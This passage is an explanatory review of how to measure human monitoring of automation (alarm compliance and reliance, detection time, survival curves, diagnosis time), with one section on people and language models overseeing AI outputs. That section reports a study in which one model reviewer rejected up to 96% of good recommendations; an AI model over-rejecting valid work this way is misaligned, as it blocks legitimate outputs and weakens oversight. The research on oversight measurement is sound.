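| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Miss-prone | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, people responded as quickly as they did with the perfect aid, and they always agreed with it. They also checked the gauge, and accepted only 5% of the aid's misses. With the false-alarm-prone aid, people were about four times slower to respond to a correct warning, presumably because they were checking it first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms.

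False alarms also seem to have reduced reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured how far the joystick target strayed before any failure or false alarm in each trial, when people who trusted the aid to alert them could have given the target their full attention. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone aid, and between about 100 and 130 in the other two groups. So people with the false-alarm-prone aid were apparently still watching the gauge when the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had already tracked pilots' eye movements and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention to the raw readings and away from their other tasks.

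The effect on reliance may have other explanations. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so people could expect a warning within seconds and had good reason to look at the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the early looks did not make responses faster. They also suggest that the frequent interruptions were themselves disruptive, or that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust everything the aid does. Each group had about eight people, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

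That study also used extreme aids that made only one kind of error. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green cue. Both cues were sometimes wrong. The paper measured compliance as the drop in the response criterion c after a red cue, compared with no cue, and reliance as the rise in c after a green one. Unlike response time, these measures do not mix willingness to act with speed.

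Compliance was about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. Reliance, however, depended on the accuracy of the red cues. People relied on the green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but showed no sign of doing so when red cues were right only 75% of the time, even though the green cues were equally accurate in both conditions. Every trial showed a cue and ended with feedback, so false alarms were no more conspicuous than misses, at least on the screen. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something.

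These students would have done better by always following the cues. In the groups with the better cues, the students' d′ was about 0.9 to 1.2 without help and 2.1 to 2.4 with it, but the cues alone had a d′ of 3.03. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes the same pattern in earlier research, in which people shifted their criterion toward the aid's advice but not far enough.

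These findings suggest that false alarms are worse than misses for the team, but results are mixed. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), cited by Wiczorek and colleagues, a few misses were enough to reduce reliance sharply, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of true alarms.

### Setting the alarm for the team

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and its operator as two imperfect detectors with partly overlapping information, where the operator examines the evidence after the alarm sounds. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the alarm's threshold interacted with the operator's way of monitoring, and the threshold that was best for the alarm alone was not best for the pair. They therefore argued against the usual practice of choosing the threshold that gives the alarm itself the best detection and false-alarm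 rates.

A simplified example of my own numbers would run as follows.

Suppose a shift has 10,000 checks, 10 of them with a fault, and the alarm can be set to have either operator A's hit and false-alarm rates or operator B's. With the A setting, the alarm catches nine faults and sounds about 509 times, compared with seven faults and about 107 alarms with the B setting. If the operator has time to investigate only 100 alarms and cannot tell in advance which are true, the team finds fewer than two faults with the A setting and six or seven with the B setting. If the operator had time to investigate every alarm, the team would find more faults with the A setting. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommended setting the threshold according to the operator's workload, and expected large gains from this.

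### How unreliable can an aid be?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon tried to find the point at which an imperfect aid becomes worse than none. According to Rein and colleagues, they collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no significant difference, then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the percentage of cases it got right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

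Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their crossover was similar, at 65%, but the interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from the aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover. Most participants were not experts in the task, and Rein and colleagues suspect that an imperfect aid is more likely to hurt people who already perform well.

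A bigger problem is that reliability combines misses and false alarms into one number. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, one of the two that found harm, both imperfect aids were 60% reliable. But the false-alarm-prone aid had large negative effects (about −2.2 and −2.4 standard deviations on two measures), while the effects of the miss-prone aid were −1.0 and +0.4.

Reliability also depends on how common faults are. Because signals were rare, one aid in the re-analysis was 95% reliable even though it caught only 40% of them. An alarm that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable in a plant with one fault per 1,000 checks.

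Whether the Conflict Probe exceeds the 70% crossover depends on what counts as a correct rejection. The tests included every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically, although an actual conflict meant less than 5 miles and 1,000 feet. Many of these pairs would never have worried a controller. The software was 96% reliable when the absence of an alert for such pairs counted as a correct rejection, but only 19% reliable when correct rejections were excluded. The 70% figure is therefore useful as a rough warning about poor aids, but it is a weak basis for approving a particular one.

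### Judging people who check AI outputs

The same measures can be applied to people who review the outputs of an AI system. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat an error in the output as the signal, so flagging a wrong output is a hit and flagging a correct one is a false alarm. They argue that human oversight can only work if people detect errors reliably, and that separating sensitivity from response bias helps to explain why they fail. A reviewer who cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones may need better information or training, while one who can but rarely flags any may be under pressure to approve outputs quickly.

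Langer and colleagues extend this to unfair outputs, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness. For example, a set of loan decisions might approve two groups at equal rates but reject more of the creditworthy applicants in one of them. A reviewer's objection would be a false alarm if the standard is equal approval rates, but a hit if it is equal treatment of creditworthy applicants, so two researchers could calculate different values of d′ from the same answers.

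According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. A low d′ could result from a failure at any of these points. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but measuring that oversight by d′ takes effort. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with experiments in each setting, which are expensive.

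*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* proposes mixing true but surprising statements in with the false ones and penalising people who change the true ones, to avoid rewarding people who are suspicious of everything.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection to look for effects of AI advice that accuracy scores would miss. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them misleading. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations had a lower response criterion (c), by 0.19 for a bare recommendation and 0.34 for one with an explanation, so they accepted a theme on weaker evidence. Those who could explore the evidence with the AI's help, but received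 no recommendation, did not differ significantly from people working alone.

A hit in this experiment meant recognising a real theme, not catching an AI mistake, so the results are only indirectly relevant to oversight. Each person judged only ten sets of words in training and ten in the test, so individual values of d′ and c are very imprecise.

When the overseer is an AI, false alarms can be the main problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models rejected over 99% of the bad recommendations. But one model's rejection rate for good recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accompanying account of how the recommendation had been checked grew more detailed, while the rates for two Anthropic models hardly changed.

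Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion, with no loss of sensitivity. That is plausible, but hard to establish when hit rates are so close to 100%. If the worst model's hit rate had stayed at exactly 99%, its d′ would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.6. To keep d′ at 2.1, the hit rate would have had to rise to about 99.995%, and 19 tasks are too few to distinguish that from 99%.

### Monitoring without separate trials

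Correct rejections have a natural count when an operator reviews outputs one at a time, but not when the operator watches a process continuously. If an operator watches a gauge for an hour in which nothing goes wrong, nobody can say how many times the operator correctly decided not to report a fault.

A researcher can divide the hour into windows and count each as a check, but the answer then depends on the length of the window. Suppose one operator detects 90% of faults and raises six false alarms per fault-free hour, and another detects 70% and raises one:

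| Length of window | Windows per hour | d′ with 90% and six false alarms | d′ with 70% and one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 2.56 | 2.65 |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 3.41 | 3.30 |
| 1 second | 3,600 | 4.22 | 3.98 |

With one-minute windows, the operator who raises fewer false alarms appears slightly more sensitive. With shorter windows, the other operator does, even though neither has changed their behavior. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing their task into 30-second trials, each with at most one failure and one response, but work in few real control rooms is divided into such trials.

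Another reason the theory fits gradual faults badly is that it requires every moment to be either "fault" or "no fault", and a valve that is starting to leak is somewhere in between. Parasuraman and colleagues developed a fuzzy version of the theory, which allows an event to be partly a fault and a response to be partly a warning. In the Conflict Probe tests, two aircraft that passed just outside the 5-mile limit counted as partly in conflict, because many controllers would have wanted to watch them. This scoring raised the best share of true alerts from 20% to 35% without any change to the software.

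For continuous monitoring, it is usually safer to report the detection rate and the number of false alarms per hour. Both are countable, and a plant manager can use the false alarm rate to estimate how many needless investigations to expect in a shift. However, the two figures do not combine into a single measure of sensitivity. If one operator detects more faults but also raises more false alarms, the figures alone are not enough to determine which operator is better at telling a fault from normal operation.

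## The time taken to detect a fault

Detection time runs from a stated starting event to the first sign that the operator has noticed the fault. Experimenters choose different starting and ending events, which can change the result several-fold, as in the earlier stuck-valve timeline.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Detection time can be measured from the onset of the fault, from the first symptom the operator could have seen, or from the alarm. *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968) illustrates the difference. In this early experiment, 18 airline pilots each flew 39 landing approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator. In 24 of these, the autopilot failed in pitch (nose up or down) or roll (wings tilting) at a height between 450 and 100 feet. Half of these failures were passive, meaning the autopilot just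 stopped responding. In the other half, it also moved the controls slowly, so the aircraft drifted by roughly a quarter of a degree per second.

Detection time ran from the onset of the failure until the pilot had called it out and disconnected the failed part of the autopilot. Without a warning light, pilots took an average of 15.7 seconds for passive failures and 7.2 seconds for slow drifts.

For some of the 15.7 seconds, there was probably nothing for the pilots to see. After an autopilot stops, the aircraft stays close to the right path until a gust or a change in the wind requires a correction that the autopilot doesn't make. When pilots responded to passive pitch failures, the nose had moved by only about 0.6 degrees on average. Vreuls and colleagues concluded that a missing correction is much harder to notice than a wrong one. That may be true, but measuring detection time from the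 onset of the failure cannot separate slow noticing from a late symptom. Measuring from the first visible symptom would, provided the experimenter decides beforehand how large a deviation counts as visible.

On other approaches, a panel lit up to show which part of the autopilot had failed. The monitoring system behind it took five seconds to recognise a failure. Pilots with the panel responded to slow drifts 7.2 seconds after onset, or about two seconds after the light, but pilots without it also took 7.2 seconds. The panel did help with passive failures, reducing the response time to 8.4 seconds after onset.

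The choice of ending event matters just as much. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, ran two experiments, with 29 and 24 pilots, in a simulator of a Piper Malibu, a small private aircraft. They told the pilots that the study was about the routine use of autopilots, then made the autopilot or a related system fail four times during the flight. These are the results of the second experiment, all timed from onset:

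| Failure | Ending event | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden roll | First response | 3.2 s | 3.1 s |
| | Autopilot disconnected | 7.3 s | 3.1 s |
| Slow downward drift of the nose | First response | 16.6 s | 12.5 s |
| | Autopilot disconnected | 24.8 s | 15.4 s |
| Trim running nose-down | First response | 12.2 s | 6.1 s |
| | Circuit breaker pulled | 36.4 s | 16.1 s |
| Faulty attitude indicator | First diagnosis | 48.8 s | 34.8 s |
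| | Faulty instrument identified | 58.8 s | 39.6 s |

For the sudden roll, the mean time to disconnect the autopilot was more than double the mean time to first response, while the medians were the same. Most pilots disconnected the autopilot almost at once, but a few left it on much longer, one for 43 seconds. They may still have noticed the roll quickly. In the first experiment, which used a gentler roll, 18 pilots disconnected the autopilot as their first response, after 5.9 seconds on average. Another ten overpowered it by hand first and disconnected it after 26.3 seconds on average. Some pilots said they preferred to fly through a mild malfunction while working out what was wrong, so their disconnection times reflect this strategy as well as how quickly they detected the fault.

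An earlier ending event has the opposite problem, because people also move the controls for reasons unrelated to the fault. The fastest first response to the slow downward drift came a third of a second after onset. By then the nose had moved less than a tenth of a degree, so this was almost certainly a coincidence. Experimenters can estimate how often this happens by counting control movements in matching periods without a fault.

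An alarm is also a poor point to start timing from when the person cannot hear it. Two pilots in the first experiment never heard the high-pitched trim warning, possibly because of hearing loss, and responded only when the aircraft began to behave oddly.

### The time available

American certification tests for autopilots in small aircraft made this comparison explicit. When Beringer and Harris wrote, the tests for cruising flight allowed the pilot about one second to notice an obvious malfunction and three more before acting, and the aircraft was not to bank beyond 60 degrees in that time. An aircraft rolling at 15 degrees per second reaches 60 degrees in four seconds. At 5 degrees per second it takes twelve, so a response that is too slow for the faster roll could still be in time for the slower one.

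In the sudden-roll test, the median disconnection time of 3.1 seconds was within the four seconds, but about one pilot in five took five seconds or more. All 24 pilots still recovered, and their steepest bank averaged only 38 degrees. Most had turned the control yoke against the roll before or while disconnecting, so the disconnection time alone would overstate the danger of the failure.

The time to first response alone would have made the trim failure look less dangerous than it was. Trim holds the nose at a set angle without constant pressure on the controls. When the trim ran nose-down, the autopilot at first compensated, which hid the problem, and only pulling a circuit breaker stopped the runaway for good. Three-quarters of the pilots first responded within ten seconds, but 13 of the 24 still exceeded the aircraft's speed limit or came to the point of hitting the ground, at which point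 the experimenters froze the simulator. In one typical run, that happened 18 seconds after onset, and the median time to pull the breaker was 16 seconds, which left almost no margin.

Driving researchers have included the time available in the measure. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied automated steering that fails without warning. Drivers in a simulator watched the car steer itself around a bend. At some point the steering became slightly too sharp or too shallow, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. They took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

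Mole and colleagues described each failure by T, the number of seconds before the car would cross the edge if the driver did nothing. They scored each response by the margin M, the number of seconds still left when the driver pulled the paddle. On average,

M = 0.33 + 0.36T,

and since the detection time is T − M, it comes to 0.64T − 0.33. With two seconds available, the average driver responds after about 0.95 seconds and has 1.05 to spare. With five seconds available, the response takes about 2.9 seconds and leaves 2.1. The slower response is the safer one. A laboratory that tests gentle failures will therefore report longer detection times than one that tests severe failures, even if its drivers are just as attentive.

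The margins also varied widely around these averages. About 61% of the variation in the model's predictions came from differences between responses by the same driver, and about 35% from differences between drivers. If that holds on real roads, choosing drivers with quick average responses would remove only part of the risk, because those drivers sometimes respond slowly. Listening for target letters while supervising the car reduced drivers' margins by about a tenth of a second, which is small compared with this variation.

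### Operators who never notice

An operator who misses a fault has no detection time. Most published mean detection times exclude these cases, and excluding them can make the worse design look better.

Suppose ten operators use design A, ten others use design B, and each operator has up to 60 seconds to detect one fault. With A, seven operators detect the fault, at 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 20 seconds, and three never do. With B, all ten detect it, at 5, 7, 9, 10, 13, 16, 22, 30, 40 and 50 seconds.

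| Measure | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of detected cases | 10.6 s | 20.2 s |
| Mean with each miss counted as 60 s | 25.4 s | 20.2 s |
| Mean if the test had stopped at 30 s, with misses counted as 30 s | 16.4 s | 17.2 s |
| Median of all ten operators | 13.5 s | 14.5 s |

The mean of detected cases strongly favours A, partly because it excludes A's three worst operators, who missed the fault. B's slowest operators eventually detected it, so their long times raise B's mean. Counting each miss as 60 seconds reverses the ranking, but that value depends on when the experimenter ended the test. If the test had lasted 30 seconds, A would have been slightly ahead again.

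If misses are counted at the time limit, the mean detection time can be interpreted as the average time the fault went unnoticed during the test. It is a good measure if the limit matches the time before the fault would cause harm, but otherwise it is arbitrary.

The median avoids the problem of choosing a penalty. With all ten operators ranked by detection time and the misses placed last, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth times. For A, these are 12 and 15 seconds, so the median is 13.5 seconds, however long the three who missed the fault might have needed. If half or more of the operators miss the fault, the median may lie beyond the end of the test and should then be reported as "more than 60 seconds". But the median does not reflect how the slower half of the group performed, which is where A and B differ most.

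A survival curve keeps all of this information. It plots the share of operators who have not yet detected the fault against the time since the clock started. Its name comes from medicine, where the same kind of curve shows the share of patients still alive.

| Time since onset | Not yet detected, A | Not yet detected, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 60% | 60% |
| 20 s | 30% | 40% |
| 30 s | 30% | 20% |
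| 60 s | 30% | 0% |

Up to 22 seconds, the number of operators who have detected the fault is the same with design A as with design B, or one higher. From 30 seconds on, more operators have detected it with B. A is slightly better for a fault that does harm after 20 seconds, but B is much better for one that does harm after a minute. With only ten operators per design, the difference at 20 seconds is far too small to rely on.

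Observation of some operators may end early, for example because a session runs out of time. The Kaplan–Meier method handles this by counting only the unaware operators still under observation at each detection. It calculates the share of them who remain unaware, then multiplies these shares across detections. Suppose one of A's three non-detectors had to stop after 10 seconds. By then four of the ten operators had detected the fault, so the curve stands at 60%. Five unaware operators are still under observation when one of them detects the fault at 12 seconds, so the curve falls to 60% × 4/5, or 48%. The method assumes that the person who left would have done about as well as those who stayed.

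Trials in the steering experiment ended after 15 seconds. In about 14% of the trials that Mole and colleagues analysed for detection, the driver had not taken over by then. These were mostly gentle failures in which the driver still had time to respond, so the lack of a takeover did not mean an accident. But averaging only the recorded times would make responses to gentle failures look faster than they were.

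Misses also affect how to interpret the detection times in the autopilot experiment. Vreuls and colleagues counted a failure as missed if the pilot had not seen it within 30 seconds. Across all warning conditions, pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures but only 5 of 216 slow drifts. Without a warning light, they missed 21 of 72 passive failures and 2 of 72 drifts.

The published mean of 15.7 seconds for passive failures without a warning seems to leave out the misses, which were 21 of the 72 cases. With those included at 30 seconds each, the standard deviation would be much larger than the published 3.3 seconds. Counting each miss as 30 seconds raises the mean to about 19.9 seconds for passive failures, but only from 7.2 to 7.8 seconds for drifts. Even these figures are too low, because a pilot who had not noticed the failure after 30 seconds would have needed longer. The pilots had also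 learned to expect a failure on every approach, which probably made them quicker than they would be in service.

In their first experiment, Beringer and Harris excluded three pilots who never diagnosed a slow pitch drift, along with one extreme time. The remaining pilots who experienced that failure took 46 seconds on average to disconnect the autopilot. This average is a fair description of pilots who eventually solved the problem, but it is too low as an estimate of how long such a failure might continue.

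### Buying speed with false alarms

An operator can detect faults sooner by reporting them on weaker evidence, but this also causes more false alarms. A simple model gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. Suppose an operator reads a gauge once a second, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 per reading, and reports a fault whenever a reading is above a cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the average when there is no fault.

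If the chance that a reading exceeds the cut-off during a fault is p, the average detection time is 1/p seconds. If the chance in normal operation is q, the operator raises 3,600q false alarms per hour.

| Cut-off | Average detection time | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 s | 82 |
| 3 | 6.3 s | 4.9 |
| 4 | 44 s | 0.1 |

The operator's sensitivity is the same in all three rows, but someone who saw only the detection times would think the operator in the first row was 22 times better than the one in the last.

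Averaging several readings can make detection both faster and more accurate than in the middle row. If the operator averages four readings at a time and reports a fault when the average is above 1.5, the operator takes an average of 4.8 seconds to detect a fault that starts with a new group of readings, and raises 1.2 false alarms per hour.

Gai and Curry (1977), in *Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing*, proposed that pilots do something similar. They compare each instrument with what it should show and add up the differences until the total is large enough for a decision. Pilots should therefore detect large failures faster than small ones. According to Gawron, tests found this, but with only two pilots. The steering results also fit the idea. When failures were gentler, drivers took over with more seconds left before the car would reach the edge, as if a small, lasting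 error had counted as much as a large, brief one.

Pilots in the autopilot experiment may have gained speed and detections by accepting more false alarms. Besides the panel that named the failure, Vreuls and colleagues tested a caution light that indicated only that something was wrong. For passive failures, the light reduced misses from 21 to 16 out of 72, but false alarms rose from two to four and wrong responses from three to four. The average response time fell from 15.7 to 14.3 seconds, which was not significant. Vreuls and colleagues suspected that the pilots were guessing, but the counts are too small to prove it. With the panel, misses fell to two, false alarms to one and the response time to 8.4 seconds, so nothing suggests that pilots had simply lowered their threshold for reporting a failure.

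Detection times from two designs can be compared only when their false-alarm rates are similar, or when the faster design also has fewer false alarms. If the faster design has more, the experimenter can ask the operators to be more or less cautious and measure both designs again at several false-alarm rates.

### Controlling or watching

Researchers in the 1970s disagreed about whether people detect faults sooner when they control a process themselves or when they watch automation do it.

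In Ephrath and Curry's (1977) *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility, with the autopilot controlling the sideways path, the vertical path, both or neither. Gawron reports that pilots took longer to detect a failure when they were flying the affected axis by hand, and that those were the only failures they missed. Workload was lowest when they only monitored the autopilot and highest when they were flying. Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from that of flying by hand, and concluded that flying by hand affected detection beyond the added workload.

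Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, came to the opposite conclusion about speed. Five student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watched a simulated autopilot do it. Occasionally the cursor began to respond more sluggishly to the controls and became harder to steer, and the students had to pull a trigger when they noticed. If they did not respond within six seconds, the system went back to normal and the failure counted as missed.

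All five students detected failures faster when they were controlling. Wickens and Kessel's explanation was that a person at the controls can feel a failure as well as see the error on the screen, because the hand has to move differently to keep the cursor on target once the cursor starts to respond differently. In line with this, hand movements sped up shortly after a failure, and faster movements tended to go with earlier detections.

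Wickens and Kessel described controllers as only slightly less accurate than watchers at detecting failures, but their figures for individual students suggest a larger difference. With no additional task, the five students detected an average of 48% of failures within six seconds when controlling and 69% when watching. They raised false alarms in about 12% and 14%, respectively, of the six-second periods without a failure. Controllers raised slightly fewer false alarms, so a greater readiness to report failures does not explain their speed. But their mean detection time covers a smaller share of the failures, the same problem as with design A. Controllers' detections accumulated rapidly for the first second or two and then slowed down, whereas watchers' detections built up more steadily. A designer might therefore prefer controllers if failures must be detected within two seconds, but watchers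 if six seconds are available.

The same researchers later found a clearer advantage for controlling. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), 18 people either controlled or watched, and those who controlled detected failures faster and more accurately. People who had first learned by controlling were also better at detecting failures when they later watched, but practice at watching did not help those who went on to control. This could explain why accuracy was no better when controlling in the 1977 experiment, in which the same five students did both and could apply what they had learned from controlling to watching.

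The explanation based on the feel of the joystick is less certain. Gawron describes another experiment in which Kessel and Wickens compared a joystick that resisted the hand with one that moved freely. They expected the free-moving one to make failures harder to detect, but it did not. People can still sense the position and speed of their hand without resistance, so this result is evidence against the importance of force more than against the whole explanation.

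To reconcile these findings, William Rouse, an engineer who studied how people control complex systems, proposed in 1981 (quoted by Gawron) that controlling a system helps a person detect failures if it provides cues that directly reveal the failure and if the workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, controlling only takes attention away from looking for failures. The cursor task meets both conditions, but landing an aircraft by hand is a lot of work.

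Cues seem to explain more of the disagreement than workload does. Wickens and Kessel tried to reproduce the effect of a high workload by having the students balance a second, unstable cursor with the other hand. Detection worsened about equally for watchers and controllers, so the controllers still detected failures faster. But the two laboratories used very different kinds of failure. In the cursor task, a failure changed how the system responded, and the person had to control it in a new way. In the landing experiments, as Wickens and Kessel point out, a failure pushed the aircraft gradually off its path, and the pilot could correct this with the usual movements, so the pilot's hand would have felt little that was new.

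Such corrections can even hide a failure, because a pilot who keeps steering the aircraft back on course removes the error that would have revealed it. The autopilot in the landing experiments did not adapt in this way, so the error stayed visible on the instruments. In a 1969 experiment by Laurence Young, which Wickens and Kessel also discuss, observers watched the display of another person who was controlling the system and adapting to its failures. The observers took two to five times as long as the controllers to detect a failure, perhaps in part because the other person's corrections removed the evidence.

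Vreuls and colleagues also made the pilots' instruments fail. Most of these failures raised a small warning flag on the instrument, which the pilot could see but not feel through the controls. Pilots who were only watching the autopilot missed 2 of 216 instrument failures. Those flying pitch by hand missed 24 of 216, and those flying roll by hand missed 34. This is what Rouse's account predicts when controlling adds work without adding cues. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the pilots flying by hand had just dealt with an autopilot failure, sometimes only 20 seconds earlier, and may not have expected another failure so soon.

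Response times to the same instrument failures did not differ reliably between pilots who were watching and pilots who were flying by hand. Judged by response times alone, flying by hand would have appeared to make no difference.

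## The time taken to diagnose and compensate for a fault

An operator who has noticed a fault still has to find its cause, limit its effects and get it repaired. People often report all of this as a single "recovery time", which can mean at least four different intervals. In one version of the stuck-valve example, the alarm sounds at 25 s and the operator opens a bypass before ordering the repair.

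| Interval, timed from the alarm | Ends when | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first effective action | Operator opens the bypass (40 s) | 15 s |
| Time until the process is within limits | Pressure returns to its range (60 s) | 35 s |
| Time to a correct diagnosis | Operator orders the correct repair (65 s) | 40 s |
| Time to a finished repair | Repair ends (125 s) | 100 s |

A plant manager worried about damage needs the 35 seconds, while someone testing a diagnostic display needs the 40.

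The first effective action is the hardest of the four to time. A computer can log every action, but a researcher can determine which one worked only afterwards, by checking that the pressure moved back towards its range and stayed there. If an operator tries three valves within ten seconds, the researcher may be unable to tell which one helped.

### Fault identification time and out-of-target time

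In AutoCAMS, Manzey and colleagues measure fault identification time from the master alarm to the correct repair order. They also measure out-of-target time, the number of seconds that oxygen, the most critical quantity, is outside its range while a fault is present.

Fault identification time keeps running after a wrong repair order, so it reflects mistakes as well as slowness. It also measures diagnosis only indirectly. One operator may work out the cause after 20 seconds but steady the oxygen by hand before opening the repair menu. Another may guess at random, which is right about one time in nine when there are nine possible malfunctions.

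Fault identification time and time out of range can rank the same operators in opposite orders. Suppose the capsule's oxygen leaves its range just as the alarm sounds. One operator orders the correct repair after 20 seconds and leaves the oxygen alone during the 60-second repair. Another brings the oxygen back by hand within 10 seconds, holds it there, and orders the correct repair after 50 seconds. The first operator has the better fault identification time, 20 seconds against 50, but the oxygen is out of range for 80 seconds instead of 10.

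### Acting before the cause is known

The second operator could compensate without a diagnosis because several faults have the same short-term remedy. If oxygen is low, letting more in helps whether the valve is blocked or leaking. Engineers can use similar shortcuts in large computer systems. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta investigate failures with the help of an AI agent. They can end some failures by undoing a recent software change or sending traffic elsewhere, and they continue to refine the diagnosis while the service recovers.

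Acting early can also help the operator diagnose the fault. If undoing a change does not restore the service, that change is less likely to be the only cause. In AutoCAMS, the most complex faults produce such similar readings that the operator has to intervene to tell them apart. Researchers therefore can't always divide the response into diagnosis followed by action.

The usual remedy may be wrong for the actual fault. If a defective sensor shows low oxygen when the true level is normal, an operator who adds oxygen pushes the true level too high. A score based on the displayed value would count this as a success, so out-of-target time should be based on the true value, which is available in a simulator but may not be in a real control room.

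### How far out of range

Out-of-target time also treats a slight deviation and a dangerous one alike. An alternative is to add up the size of the deviation over every second that it lasts. If d(t) is the distance outside the permitted range at time t, and zero whenever the process is inside it, this gives

area = ∫ d(t) dt.

On a graph of pressure against time, it is the area between the curve and the edge of the permitted range. If the pressure moves steadily out to a peak and steadily back, the area is half the peak multiplied by the duration. Here are three invented deviations of that shape:

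| Deviation | Time out of range | Peak | Area | Area using d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and shallow | 100 s | 0.5 kPa | 25 | 8 |
| Medium | 40 s | 2 kPa | 40 | 53 |
| Brief and deep | 10 s | 5 kPa | 25 | 83 |

The brief, deep deviation is the best of the three by time out of range and ties with the long, shallow one by area. Squaring the deviations before summing them makes the brief, deep one the worst, which is appropriate if harm grows faster than the deviation. For a tank that bursts above a certain pressure, only the peak pressure matters.

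The area is also harder to combine across variables. Seconds out of range mean the same thing for oxygen and temperature, but adding an area in degrees to one in kilopascals requires deciding how many degrees are as bad as one kilopascal. Reporting the duration together with the peak avoids that decision. Network engineers face the same choice, and *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) pairs a measure of a disruption's overall severity with its downtime, the number of time steps for which service quality is below an acceptable level.

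### Time required and time available

Nuclear engineers compare the time required for a crew to respond to a fault with the time available before the fault would cause harm that the crew can no longer prevent. The time required covers noticing the fault, deciding what to do and doing it. Comparing one typical figure for each is not enough because crews vary, and if the median crew needs exactly the time available, half of all crews will be too late.

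The human cognitive reliability method, which Hannaman and colleagues developed in 1984 using data from nuclear simulators, turns this comparison into a probability. An analyst first estimates the median time M that crews need, from simulator runs, interviews or expert judgement, and adjusts it for experience, stress and the quality of the controls. If the time available is T, then for well-practised actions the probability that a crew does not respond in time is

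P = exp{−[(T/M − 0.7)/0.407]^1.2}.

In a published example, a reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew has to insert the control rods. The median crew takes 10 seconds to notice and 15 to act. The analyst adds 28% for stress, which raises the total to 32 seconds. The crew has 79 seconds before the pressure becomes too high, so T/M is about 2.5 and P is about 0.3%.

This result is very sensitive to the median. If the median were 40 seconds instead of 32, P would be about 2%, nearly seven times as high, although the median crew would still have 39 seconds to spare. An estimate of the median based on expert judgement could easily be wrong by 8 seconds. The method also applies the same curve to crews that never notice the problem and crews that respond slowly, and it leaves out crews that quickly do the wrong thing.

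The two times must also start from the same event. If the 79 seconds ran from the start of the fault but the crew's 32 seconds ran from an alarm 20 seconds later, the real margin would be 27 seconds instead of 47.

### Finding the source of a fault

A display that helps people notice a fault may not help them explain it. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) found this in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, when they repeatedly redesigned a display for monitoring the health of several unmanned aircraft. Five experienced military operators tested each version in a simulated control room.

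At first, the operators compared 13 readings per aircraft with a paper checklist and could see only one aircraft at a time. They took 13 minutes on average (standard deviation 6 minutes) to find the source of a fault. The next version marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, and showed all the aircraft at once. The operators then detected most faults early, after 5 seconds on average, but took as long as before to find the source.

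Several versions later, the researchers added a graph of how each reading had changed over time. The operators then found the source in under 5 minutes in 95% of cases. Presumably a low reading is easier to explain when operators can see whether it fell suddenly or drifted down over an hour.

The same five people used every version in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the improvement. But practice is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop, because the average had stayed at about 13 minutes through all the earlier versions. Five operators are too few to estimate the improvement precisely. Porat and colleagues note that the graphs suit only mature systems, where engineers already know which fault produces which pattern.

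An operator could supervise 15 to 17 aircraft with the previous version but only up to 10 with the graphs, mainly because operators spent more time looking for the sources of faults. Measuring diagnosis time alone would not have revealed this drop in capacity.

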